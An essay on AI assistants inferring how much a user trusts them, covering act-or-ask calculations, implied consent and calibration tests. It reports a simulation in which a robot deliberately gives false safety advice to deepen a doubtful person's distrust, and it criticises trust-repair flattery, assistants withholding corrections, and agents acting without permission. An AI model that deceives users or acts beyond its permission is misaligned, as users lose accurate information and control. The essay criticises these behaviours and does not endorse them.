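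An estimate of trust that is too low also does harm. Mara once wrote "I never trust these things with numbers", and the assistant's note now reads "distrusts AI; avoid numerical suggestions". Months later she types an invoice herself and leaves out a line worth £400. The assistant finds the error in a routine check but doesn't mention it because of the note. Mara had expressed doubt about the assistant's arithmetic, but she hadn't asked it to keep quiet about her own mistakes.

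Models are already less likely to correct users who seem unwilling to hear a correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied whether the user's message itself signalled openness to disagreement. Without any profile, the models wrongly went along with the claim in 34.2 per cent of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it. A stored note that the user is distrustful might have a similar effect on every later reply, even when she is willing to listen. She may then find the assistant less useful and trust it less, which would seem to confirm the note.

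The opposite response is to try to repair the relationship, which is sensible if the user lost trust through a misunderstanding but harmful if she was right. Suppose the assistant adds up invoices wrongly whenever they contain two currencies. Mara catches one of these errors and her trust score falls to 0.3. A program built to raise the score again could apologise warmly, ask about her holiday and show her a run of simple invoices with correct totals. This would look like good service to her, and her trust might well recover even though the fault was still there.

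She needs a correct total, or a plain statement that the assistant can't yet handle two currencies. Her lower trust in the assistant was accurate, and an apology that raised it again would leave her worse informed if the fault remained.

### A robot that lowers trust on purpose

A program can end up manipulating a person's trust even when trust isn't its goal. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, and entering a dangerous site without it harms the person's health. The robot tracks trust with the Beta model and chooses its advice to keep the combined loss of time and health low.

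The robot's plan depended on what it assumed people do when they don't follow its advice. Under the *disuse* assumption, they ignore the advice and use their own judgement, while under *reverse psychology* they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. In both cases, the probability that they follow the advice equals their trust.

Guo and colleagues' cost settings show why the second assumption leads to trouble. At a site with a threat, the cost works out at 61 points with gear and 110 without. Say the robot is practically certain of a threat and trust is 0.3. If it honestly recommends the gear, the person wears it with probability 0.3, and the expected cost is

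0.3 × 61 + 0.7 × 110 = 95.3

If it advises against the gear, the person does the opposite with probability 0.7, and the expected cost is

0.7 × 61 + 0.3 × 110 = 75.7

Bad advice saves about 20 points. It also lowers trust further once the person finds the threat, which makes them more likely to reverse the robot's next recommendation. If alpha is 30 and beta is 70, one failure, which the simulation weights at 20, lowers trust from 0.3 to 0.25. The robot therefore has a reason to deepen a doubtful person's distrust. Because failures count double, it did this even with some people whose trust was slightly above the midpoint.

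To stop this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for advice that turned out to match the presence or absence of a threat. At site k the bonus is

80 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5k))

which is about 30 points at the first site and 0.04 at the last. At the first site, the bonus cuts the net cost of honest advice in the example from 95.3 to about 65, so honesty now beats the lie. In the full simulation, which also plans for later sites, the bonus made the robot honest in most situations early in the mission. It didn't help at the last site, where almost nothing remained of it and the robot misled distrustful people again. A very low starting trust could also outweigh it. At a trust of 0.1, lying at the first site saves about 39 points, looking at that site alone.

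The averages below come from 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33.

| Robot assumes people | People actually | Honesty bonus | Average cost | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | No | 768 | 0.22 |
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | Yes | 833 | 0.35 |
| Do the opposite | Use their own judgement | No | 809 | 0.22 |
| Do the opposite | Use their own judgement | Yes | 763 | 0.35 |
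| Use their own judgement | Use their own judgement | No | 711 | 0.48 |

If people really are contrary, the robot's honesty adds about 65 points to the mission cost. If the robot wrongly assumes they are contrary, it misleads them for nothing, and the mission cost is 98 points higher than under the right assumption. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus hardly affected the cost.

A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions. Nobody programmed the robot to deceive people; its deception resulted from an ordinary cost calculation and one guess about human behaviour. This matters to anyone building a planner that takes a trust estimate as an input. Starting from a different guess, Chen and colleagues' planner did something similar when it deliberately dropped bottles so that people would step in to save the glass.

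But no people took part, so the simulation can't show how many of them would do the opposite of what a robot says, or for how long. The simulated person never questions why an accurate robot keeps giving bad advice and never switches it off, though Guo and colleagues suspect that real people eventually would.

The bonus also needs care outside the simulation. In the simulation, only correct advice raises trust, so rewarding correct advice and rewarding gains in trust are equivalent. Mara's trust might also rise because of flattery or a well-timed apology, so a designer who borrows the bonus should base it on the correct total and not on her trust score.

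### Relationship levels in companion apps

Mara's assistant at least tries to estimate something about her, whereas some companion apps turn the relationship into a score that the user earns. The best-known example is Ani, an animated character in the chatbot Grok, made by xAI, which now publishes as SpaceXAI.

The relationship level rises with use. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) also describes "streaks" of regular use that unlock clothing for the character. According to online guides cited in The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Ani and a male companion called Valentine award points for long conversations, sharing hopes and dreams, and remembering earlier topics.

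What the levels unlock is less certain. DESIblitz quotes one user who said soon after the launch that the character's sexual mode opens only at "a certain relationship level". Common Sense Media confirmed the levels, the streaks and the explicit role play, but it links the clothing to streaks and doesn't report that a level opens the sexual mode. Its tests ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so they can't show how the levels work in December 2026.

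As a game score, the level may accurately reflect the hours a user has put in, but it is a poor measure of closeness because it doesn't depend on anything the user has said about feeling close. Someone who chats every evening out of boredom, or to get the next outfit, could reach the same level as someone who has come to rely on Ani for comfort. A third user might say in the first hour that Ani already means a lot to them, and remain near the bottom level.

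Sharing hopes and dreams seems a more promising sign of closeness, since people tend to confide in those they feel close to. But once the app awards points for confiding and a guide explains how to earn them, some users will confide for the points, which makes confiding weaker evidence of closeness.

If the user's account is right, the app also treats time spent as a sign that someone is ready for sexual content. Thirty hours of conversation about travel doesn't show that. The app could find out by asking directly, and the user's answer could change from day to day, whereas an earned level tends to stay in place.

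The company has its own reasons for wanting the score to rise. Full access to the companions is a paid feature, and Common Sense Media found that the companions send notifications inviting users back and act possessive about users' real friends. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes the line "Keep the human engaged" from the instructions for another Grok character, a conspiracy theorist. Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* reported in June 2026 that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. An operator in this position would gain from a score that rewards use, even if the score gave no information about how users feel.

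### People guess too

A good objection to much of this is that people routinely infer trust from hints. A new colleague asks before touching Mara's calendar, and after a month of "yes, of course" stops asking, without any formal agreement. A colleague who still asked in the second year would be exhausting, and one who waited for an explicit statement of rapport before making a joke would seem very strange. Constant questions don't protect people much either, because answering them can become a habit, as Anthropic says of the permission requests in Claude Code.

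Withholding stored information also does harm. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the assistant only memories that closely resembled the user's question. At the strictest setting they report, sycophantic failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent. A gentler filter, in which another model picked the relevant memories, kept most of the benefit of memory but left sycophancy nearly unchanged.

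These figures are evidence against discarding memories in general, and the memories in that test included plain facts and preferences, such as a user's diet. An assistant can keep everything Mara has told it without storing guesses about how she feels. Giving up only the guesses would probably lose much less, though the test didn't measure this.

The comparison with a colleague also overlooks how misjudgments get corrected. A colleague who misjudges Mara on Monday can reconsider after seeing her on Tuesday, but a stored note stays the same unless the system is designed to revise it. *MemSyco-Bench* points out that a memory can shape answers across sessions, even when the user's new question doesn't mention the subject. In its preliminary test, adding a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer cut one model's accuracy on factual questions from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent. A careless remark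 in the current chat might do as much damage, but the user can still see it.

Mara can usually tell when a colleague has become guarded or overfamiliar, and can ask why. A similar change in her assistant is harder to notice, because it consists largely of sentences the assistant leaves out. An assistant's misreading can also affect far more people than a colleague's. If an assistant with a million users mistakes a brisk tone for distrust in one user out of fifty, it holds back from 20,000 people, who are unlikely to compare their experiences.

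People, especially salespeople, also guess at trust for profit, and customers are wary of them for that reason. A user has less reason to be wary of a program that seems to have no stake in the conversation, even when the company behind it earns more the longer she stays.

A system can still make guesses about a user. Jain and colleagues warn that removing every kind of mirroring could also remove forms of personalisation and empathy that people value. This objection is strongest when a guess is small, easy to see and short-lived. If Mara writes "quick one" at ten to five, the system can reasonably guess that she wants two-line answers for the next ten minutes, and it doesn't need to record that in her file.

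## Deciding whether to act on the estimate, ask the user or leave it unused

A system risks very little by guessing that Mara wants two-line answers for the next ten minutes. If it uses an estimate of trust for anything more than this, it needs some evidence that users benefit. The best evidence so far comes from *Adjust for Trust*, in which Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested assistants that changed their behaviour as users' trust rose and fell.

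### Explanations and pauses fitted to trust

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer with its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors choosing among four diagnoses.

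Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors switched to 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and to 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. These figures alone don't prove that trust caused the mistakes. A doctor who knows little about a disease might both trust the AI more and follow it more.

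Comparisons between groups that used different assistants are more informative. One assistant added a short argument for its answer whenever the user's last rating was 4 or lower. Another added one or two reasons its answer might be wrong whenever the rating was 9 or 10. The table compares each with an assistant that never adapted, at the moments when the adaptive one added its argument or reasons.

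| User's last rating | What the assistant added | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Reasons for its answer | Down 9 to 38% | Up 10 to 19% |
| 9 or 10 | Reasons against its answer | Down 19 to 36% | Up 8 to 20% |

*Inappropriate reliance* here is the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of right advice that they rejected. The ranges cover the different tasks and AIs. Giving reasons for the answer helped most when the AI overstated its confidence. Llama 3.1, a language model, produced similar gains on the science questions. At moments of low or high trust, people's accuracy was 67.8 per cent when the model adapted and 58.4 per cent when it didn't.

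Making highly trusting users wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. The researchers showed users with low trust a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, but this helped little. The AI wasn't doing any extra thinking, so a product that copied the message would deceive its users.

Timing also mattered. An assistant that gave reasons for its answer on every problem helped less, and it made the doctors less accurate than no explanations did. The researchers suspect that people saw too many misleading explanations and stopped believing them. This is plausible because GPT-4o had written a convincing argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Comparing groups at low-trust moments is complicated because an explanation can change the next trust rating, so those moments may come from slightly different kinds of people in each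 group. But the adaptive explanations also did better across all disagreements, by a smaller margin, so that difference between groups probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

The assistant in this study became more cautious as trust rose, whereas Mara's asks and explains less as trust rises. This makes a wrong estimate much less harmful in the study. If the study's assistant overestimates someone's trust, the person reads an unnecessary caveat or waits ten seconds, but the same mistake by Mara's assistant may send a client an e-mail that she would have stopped.

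### When the program has to guess

All of these gains depended on users' own ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer the ratings from the record of the interaction. They tuned five estimators on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others.

| Estimator | Correlation with ratings | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy over its last five answers | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
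| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed record of right and wrong answers | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Smoothed record, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression that predicts each change in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

*F1* measures how well a program picks out particular cases, here the moments of high or low trust. It combines *precision*, the share of flagged moments that really belong to the category, with *recall*, the share of moments in the category that the program flags:

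F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If there are 100 moments of high trust and a program flags 100 moments, 50 of them correctly, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The program then fails to warn half of the overly trusting users, and 50 of its 100 warnings go to people who didn't need one.

If a third of all moments were high-trust, a program could get an F1 of 0.5 just by flagging every moment, with a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. The warning would then appear every time, which the study found less useful than showing it at the right moments.

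These estimators also had an advantage over Mara's assistant, because they were told after every problem whether the AI had been right. But they did not use anything people wrote. The paper suggests that language models could estimate trust from the conversation, and they might well do better. But until someone repeats the experiment with estimates in place of ratings, the 38 per cent is an argument for asking people about their trust.

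Asking users to rate their trust seems to change their behaviour very little. In a separate comparison on the science questions, people who rated their trust after every problem got 61.9 per cent right and accepted 34.8 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 60.2 per cent and 37.2 per cent for people who never rated it. But they were paid participants in a session of about 15 minutes, so we can't tell from this how soon Mara would tire of the question.

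### Working out when to ask

The usual way to decide whether to ask the user or act on a guess goes back to the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

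The same reasoning works for Mara's assistant. Let p be the probability that she would approve a particular act if asked, q the cost of asking her, and L the loss if the assistant acts and she would have said no. Acting without asking then costs (1 − p) × L on average. It is the better choice only if

(1 − p) × L < q, or p > 1 − q/L

The unit here is the nuisance of one question, so q = 1. If an unwanted shorter explanation is 4 times as bad for Mara as a question, the assistant should shorten the explanation without asking only when p is above 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If an unwanted e-mail to a client is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. When a mistake would bother her less than the question, as with a misplaced comma, the assistant should act without asking.

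The assistant can also do nothing. If Mara wants the e-mail sent with probability p, and sending it would then be worth 5 to her, doing nothing loses her 5p on average, so asking is better only if p is above 0.2. The assistant should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.98.

How bad each outcome would be is a judgement, and Mara knows better than the designer how much harm a bad e-mail would do her. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. How disruptive a question is also depends on when it is asked. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long message before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. Mara's assistant could similarly save its question for the end of a batch of drafts.

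The trust score can't stand in for p, the probability that Mara would approve one particular act. She may trust the assistant's wording at 0.9 and still refuse most e-mails that mention a discount. The assistant would also need about 150 approvals in a row, each a separate and considered decision, before it could be reasonably sure that p was above a threshold of 0.98. If p were exactly 0.98, a run of 149 approvals would still happen about 5 per cent of the time.

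Overconfidence makes the assistant underestimate the expected loss from acting. Suppose it estimates p for the shorter explanation at 0.90 when the true value is 0.70. It calculates an expected loss from acting of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the loss from asking, so it acts. The true expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than the loss from asking, so it should have asked.

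At these low stakes, the mistake adds only 0.2 to Mara's loss compared with asking. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the assistant puts p at 0.70 when the truth is 0.90, it asks, for a loss of 1, when acting would have meant a loss of 0.4. Overconfidence does far more damage with the e-mail. An estimate of 0.99 when the truth is 0.90 leads the assistant to send it, for an average loss of 5 instead of 1, while the reverse error leads to a needless question that adds only 0.5. A designer who can't tell whether the estimates are overconfident should therefore lean towards acting on small matters and asking on large ones.

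One question can also settle many cases, so when a decision will recur, asking for a rule is nearly always better than guessing. If Mara's answer covers her next 40 routine e-mails, the burden of asking is 1/40 per e-mail and the threshold rises from 0.98 to 0.9995. Hardly any inference about a person is that certain. Even for the shorter explanations, the threshold would rise to about 0.994.

The calculation also shows when an estimate is useless. If the evidence shows that p is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the assistant should ask before sending the e-mail at any value in that range, a more elaborate estimator that narrowed the range to 0.6–0.8 wouldn't change the decision.

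### Trust is not permission

Even a perfectly accurate trust score wouldn't establish that Mara has given the assistant permission to send anything. She can trust it without giving permission, just as a patient can trust a dentist completely without agreeing to an extraction. She might also let the assistant send invoices she hasn't read while she is travelling, even though she doubts its arithmetic.

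There is a reasonable case for implied consent, because people often give permission without saying so. A patient rolls up a sleeve, and the nurse gives the injection. An employee whose manager asks for a train ticket buys it without asking whether to pay. If Mara writes "tell Hendry that Thursday is fine", she has authorised the assistant to send the message, and asking her to confirm would only waste her time. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". A defender of implied consent could add that after Mara has approved forty e-mails without changes, anyone would conclude that she wants the forty-first sent too.

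But the rolled-up sleeve counts as consent because the patient knows how the nurse will interpret it and could leave the sleeve down. Mara approved forty drafts to send forty e-mails. She didn't know the assistant was counting her approvals as grounds to stop asking, so she had no reason to withhold one. She may even have approved so readily because she expected to see the next draft.

The designer could tell Mara about the counting in advance, which would make her approvals better evidence of consent. But she might miss the notice, and answering a direct question would take her about as long as reading the notice. Implied consent can reasonably cover the steps that a request obviously includes, but not a new power for the assistant that Mara never mentioned.

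The calculation needs one more term to reflect this. So far, acting unasked costs nothing if she would have agreed, but people can resent being bypassed even then. If that costs her c, the average cost of acting becomes

(1 − p) × L + p × c

If c and L are both at least q, this can't fall below q, however high p is. So if Mara cares about being asked at least as much as she minds the question, no estimate can justify skipping it.

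Asking protects Mara only if she reads the questions, and approving them can become a habit, as with the permission requests in Claude Code. If she reads only one request in ten and approves the rest blindly, most unwanted e-mails still go out. With p at 0.9 and L at 50, the expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 50, or 5.5, where 0.9 is the share of requests she approves unread. The expected loss from acting without asking is 5.

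The designer would gain much more by getting her to read every request than by no longer asking, because the loss from asking would then be only 1. That means asking less often, with one rule for routine matters and individual requests only for e-mails with a new recipient, a price or a promise.

The designer can also limit the damage from a careless "yes." Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how Copilot Cowork, an agent that completes workplace tasks, combines user approvals with permission-based access. If the system blocks Mara's assistant from e-mailing anyone outside her client list, an absent-minded click can't send a contract to a stranger. Holding each e-mail for an hour before sending it would also help, provided she checks the queue.

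### Sorting the possible uses

A designer can go through everything the estimate might change and decide in advance what each change requires.

| Use of the estimate | Examples | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible changes of style | Shorter greetings, fewer pleasantries | An easy way for the user to reverse the change |
| Changes the user should know about | Shorter explanations, added warnings or pauses | A notice when the change begins, with a way to turn it off |
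| Acts that need an explicit statement | Sending an unread e-mail, spending money, sharing personal information, starting sexual role play | The user's own statement, covering this kind of act |

Some changes look like style but belong further down the table. A friendlier tone can make a model agree with the user more, so it counts as style only if the designer has checked that the advice stays the same. Shortening an explanation can remove a caveat without Mara noticing, so the system shouldn't use the estimate to decide which caveats to include.

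Warnings that appear only at high trust are more debatable because, although they are meant to help the user, they still depend on a judgement about her that she hasn't seen. *Adjust for Trust* encourages designers to disclose that the assistant is modelling trust. A single line would be enough, such as "You've accepted my last twenty answers, so I've added a reason why this one could be wrong." This also tells her which observation led to the warning, so she can dispute that observation.

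For acts that need an explicit statement from the user, a high estimate can at most prompt the assistant to ask. The assistant can also do part of the work in advance. When LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. Mara's assistant can write the e-mail, attach the invoice and leave both in her drafts folder, where she can send them with one click.

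### Asking without presuming the answer

A badly worded question can bring the guess back in. "You seem happy with my drafts, so shall I start sending the routine ones for you?" tells Mara what she feels and then offers her a favour. Refusing would sound like a complaint, and "routine" could mean anything. A better version would be:

> For routine e-mails to existing clients, should I show you each draft before I send it, or send it without showing you? By "routine" I mean e-mails with no new prices, deadlines or promises. I'll keep showing you every draft unless you choose otherwise. You can change this in Settings.

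This version doesn't mention her feelings and gives both options equal weight. It specifies which e-mails it covers, so it will be clear whether they include a later dispute about a discount. If she closes the window without answering, nothing changes. Similarly, LookOut apologised and disappeared from the screen when a user didn't respond to its offer.

The question is only about permission. If the designer also wants a trust rating, the assistant should ask for it separately, because Mara might allow automatic sending for convenience and still give a low rating. If she refuses, the assistant shouldn't repeat the question every Monday until she says yes, because that answer would show only that she is tired of being asked. It should store her refusal with the date and ask again only when something relevant has changed, such as a new kind of e-mail that her answer didn't cover.

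### What developers' published rules require

Several developers have published rules for their models' behaviour, and OpenAI's come closest to the act-or-ask calculation. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warns of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It wants assistants to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". An action is sensitive when a wrong assumption would be expected to do a lot of harm, which corresponds to a large L. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the threshold for asking open. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version, with the advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions among the guidelines and the ban on lying among the user-level rules. Guidelines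 are the easiest part of the Model Spec to override, so a company building on OpenAI's models could probably relax this one.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets the broader aim that its model Claude should be "genuinely helpful" while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. That aim doesn't settle Mara's case by itself, because one person could argue that sending her e-mail before she has read it is helpful, since it saves her time, and another that it is unsafe, since she can't take it back.

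Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026 and invited public comment. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is about keeping humans in control and is meant to guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The ban on hidden reasoning would help Mara if it led the assistant to tell her why it had stopped showing her drafts. But a model could obey both rules and still send an e-mail she hadn't read, because if she doesn't know it is about to send one, she can't shut it down in time or examine its reasoning.

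Rules for models may not cover the software that acts on a trust score. An ordinary program around the model may keep the score, count approvals and decide when to skip the approval screen. The model might follow its developer's rules perfectly and get no signal that the program has skipped the screen, so whoever builds the program has to write the rule into it.

### A deployed inference with a route of appeal

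OpenAI already acts on inferences about its users on a very large scale, though these concern age rather than trust. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18. The signals include the user's stated age, the age of the account and the times of day the user is active. If the system predicts a minor, or isn't confident either way, it applies extra protections, such as limits on violent content and sexual role play. The prediction can override the birth date a user gave at signup.

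This fits quite well with weighing the harm each kind of error would do. Restricting an adult is annoying but reversible, while exposing a child to such content could do lasting harm. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers ended up in the teenage version by mistake.

Users can find out about the decision and challenge it. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, people whose accounts move from the adult version to the teenage one receive an e-mail and a prompt to verify their age, and their account settings show which version applies. Adults who were misjudged can verify their age with a live selfie or an identity document, depending on the country, and OpenAI then stops predicting it. The drawback is that they have to do this through Persona, an outside company they may never have heard of.

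Mara's designer could copy the notice, the visible setting and the promise to stop guessing after a correction. Overriding what the user has said is harder to justify for trust than for age. Teenagers have an obvious reason to give a false birth date, and a passport can settle the matter. No document shows how much Mara trusts her assistant, so the assistant should treat her own answer as the verification and stop guessing about whatever that answer covers.

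## Testing whether the estimate is calibrated and up to date

If the assistant records its estimate of Mara's trust before asking her about it, the designer can compare the estimate with her answer. With enough comparisons, the designer can judge how far to rely on the estimate between questions. The estimate can fail in two independent ways: its stated confidence may not match how often it is right, and it may not update when her trust changes.

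### Comparing confidence with results

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To measure how far a program falls short, they use the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester groups judgements by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and weights each gap by the group's size:

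ECE = sum over groups of (share of all judgements × |share correct − average confidence|)

Suppose a program judges 200 users to have high trust, and the designer then asks all of them. The program made 100 of the judgements at a confidence of 0.9, and 60 match what the users say. It made the other 100 at 0.6, and 55 match. The error is

0.5 × |0.60 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

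Most of this error comes from the judgements made at 0.9 confidence, which a system is also most likely to act on. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so the designer should also report whether confidence was too high or too low. Here it was too high in both groups.

A low ECE doesn't make a program useful. In this example, 115 of the 200 judgements (57.5 per cent) were right, so a program that gave every user "high trust, confidence 0.575" would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between users. It is harder to get a good *Brier score* this way. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right judgement as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The program in the example scores 0.29, while the constant answer scores 0.24.

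Small samples also make calibration hard to measure. With 25 answers in a group, even a perfectly calibrated program would show an average gap of about 0.08 between confidence and accuracy at a confidence of 0.6, just by chance. Mara would need almost a year of fortnightly questions to supply 25 answers, so the designer has to pool users, and pooling can hide large errors. If judgements made at 0.8 confidence are right for 95 per cent of chatty users and 65 per cent of terse ones, and the groups are equally large, the program looks perfectly calibrated.

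### Recalibration, and why it expires

The simplest repair uses self-reports that the designer kept out of the program's development. The designer replaces each stated confidence with the share of judgements at that confidence that matched the self-reports, so 0.9 becomes 0.60 and 0.6 becomes 0.55. If the assistant adds a warning only when a judgement of high trust is at least 75 per cent likely to be right, it would have warned 100 users before this correction and would warn none after it. Recalibration corrects the overconfidence but gives the program no new information about its users.

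A calibration test that groups estimates by confidence needs enough cases in each group. *Conf-Profile* (2025), which infers attributes such as age and occupation, found that a language model's raw confidence scores were very unevenly distributed, so it split them into five intervals with roughly equal numbers of cases.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assume that later data come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Advertising provides a much larger test of that assumption than any study of trust. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained programs to predict clicks on online adverts, then corrected the predicted probabilities using data from the hours just before each test period. With six hours of data, the correction made calibration worse in about a third of cases. Harm was much less common with twelve hours and rose again with twenty-four. A sample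 of 5 per cent of the data, spread over the twelve hours, kept 88 per cent of the benefit.

This result is about clicks rather than trust, and the best time span will certainly differ, but it favours spreading Mara's check-ins over several weeks instead of asking ten questions in one afternoon. Liu also found that the simplest program looked better calibrated when tested on randomly chosen records from the same days, where its calibration error was 55 to 62 per cent of its error on the nearest later day. The designer should therefore build the correction on earlier weeks and test it on later ones.

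The correction also goes out of date when the system changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) limits its conclusions to the recorded model versions and dates, because a provider's update can change both the answers and their calibration. Mara's designer should store the model version with each correction and test again after an update. Users can also change between updates. After a widely reported data leak, people might trust the assistant less but still send the same friendly messages.

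### What models' confidence about people is worth

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, tested how well calibrated a program's confidence was in its statements about its users. Their General User Model reads e-mails or screenshots, writes statements such as that notifications from a certain website annoy the user, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. Eighteen people ran it on their last 200 e-mails and judged a sample of the statements. They accepted 76 per cent, including every one with a confidence of 10. Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, which Shaikh and colleagues prefer because an overconfident model might wrongly assume that it knows what the user wants.

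The Brier score was 0.17, only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a confidence of 0.76 for every statement would have given. The individual confidences therefore added very little. In a second study, five people let the program watch their screens for five days. They accepted 79 per cent of the statements, and the Brier score was 0.28. The paper calls these statements calibrated too, which is hard to accept because a confidence of 0.5 for every statement would have scored better, at 0.25.

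The e-mail study shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A version of the program that couldn't retrieve its earlier statements was nearly as accurate, at 73 per cent, but its Brier score was 0.36. None of these figures concerns trust in the program, and a statement about someone's job is probably easier to get right than one about their attitude.

Newer language models can be confidently wrong about people when the cues mislead them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Three models did no better than guessing, though their average confidence ranged from 73 to 88 per cent. Claude Fable 5 got 94 per cent right, with an average confidence of 67 per cent. In five of the six models, confidence was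 either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong.

Lee chose the texts because they contradict stereotypes, and three texts are too few to show how often such errors happen. The errors still matter for trust estimates, because a polite message from a dissatisfied user is misleading in much the same way.

Confidence can also be well calibrated on average but still useless for deciding which judgements to drop. In *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) had two language models predict whether a speaker's emotion was about to change. A standard correction lowered both models' calibration error. Discarding each model's least confident predictions then improved one model's results in all six comparisons and worsened the other's in all six. Mara's designer can run the same check by dropping the least confident third of the judgements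 and seeing whether the rest match users' answers more often than the full set does.

Calibration also depends on how the program asks for a confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are better calibrated when an answer appears in the user's message than when it appears as their own. The designer could therefore put the judgement "Mara trusts the figures" into a fresh prompt and ask the model how likely it is to be true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that as tasks get harder, models' confidence falls less than their accuracy, so overconfidence is likely to be worst for the users who are hardest to read.

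### The user's last answer as the baseline

Suppose Mara answers 0.6 in eighteen fortnightly check-ins and 0.2 in the next two. A program that always predicts 0.6 is right 90 per cent of the time but misses the only change. The *persistence baseline*, which predicts that each answer will repeat the one before, also misses the fall when it happens, but it adjusts as soon as Mara reports it. It is right in 18 of 19 predictions, or about 95 per cent. In this case, a program with 90 per cent accuracy is therefore worse than one that repeats Mara's last answer.

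DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that about 77 per cent of the literature on programs that monitor mental wellbeing ignored each patient's usual state, although that state can explain over 80 per cent of the variation in some measures of mood. A program can therefore score well across many people just by learning who is generally cheerful.

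When researchers include the persistence baseline, it often predicts better than the alternatives. In *EduGage* (2026), 16 people watched educational videos while wearing sensors and rated about once a minute, from 1 to 5, how hard it was to pay attention. Predicting one minute ahead by repeating the last rating was off by 0.62 points, compared with 0.76 for a program that used the sensors. Repeating the last rating was also more accurate at two and three minutes. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared simple rules on seven sets of health-app data. Repeating the user's last assessment was the best rule in four sets, and predicting the user's own average was best in the other three.

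The persistence baseline requires the user's real previous answer. Wen and colleagues used recorded conversations in which human raters had scored the speakers' emotions. Repeating a speaker's previous score gave a concordance correlation of 0.625, while the best program that worked directly from words and voice reached 0.140. The comparison was uneven because only the persistence rule had the previous score. A program that was also given that score reached 0.629, barely better than repeating it. A Kalman filter that used the earlier scores did somewhat better, at 0.662.

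Replacing the previous score with a guess from the speaker's words and voice lowered persistence to 0.071. So repeating the assistant's guess from last month may be a very poor prediction, even though repeating what Mara said last month is a strong one.

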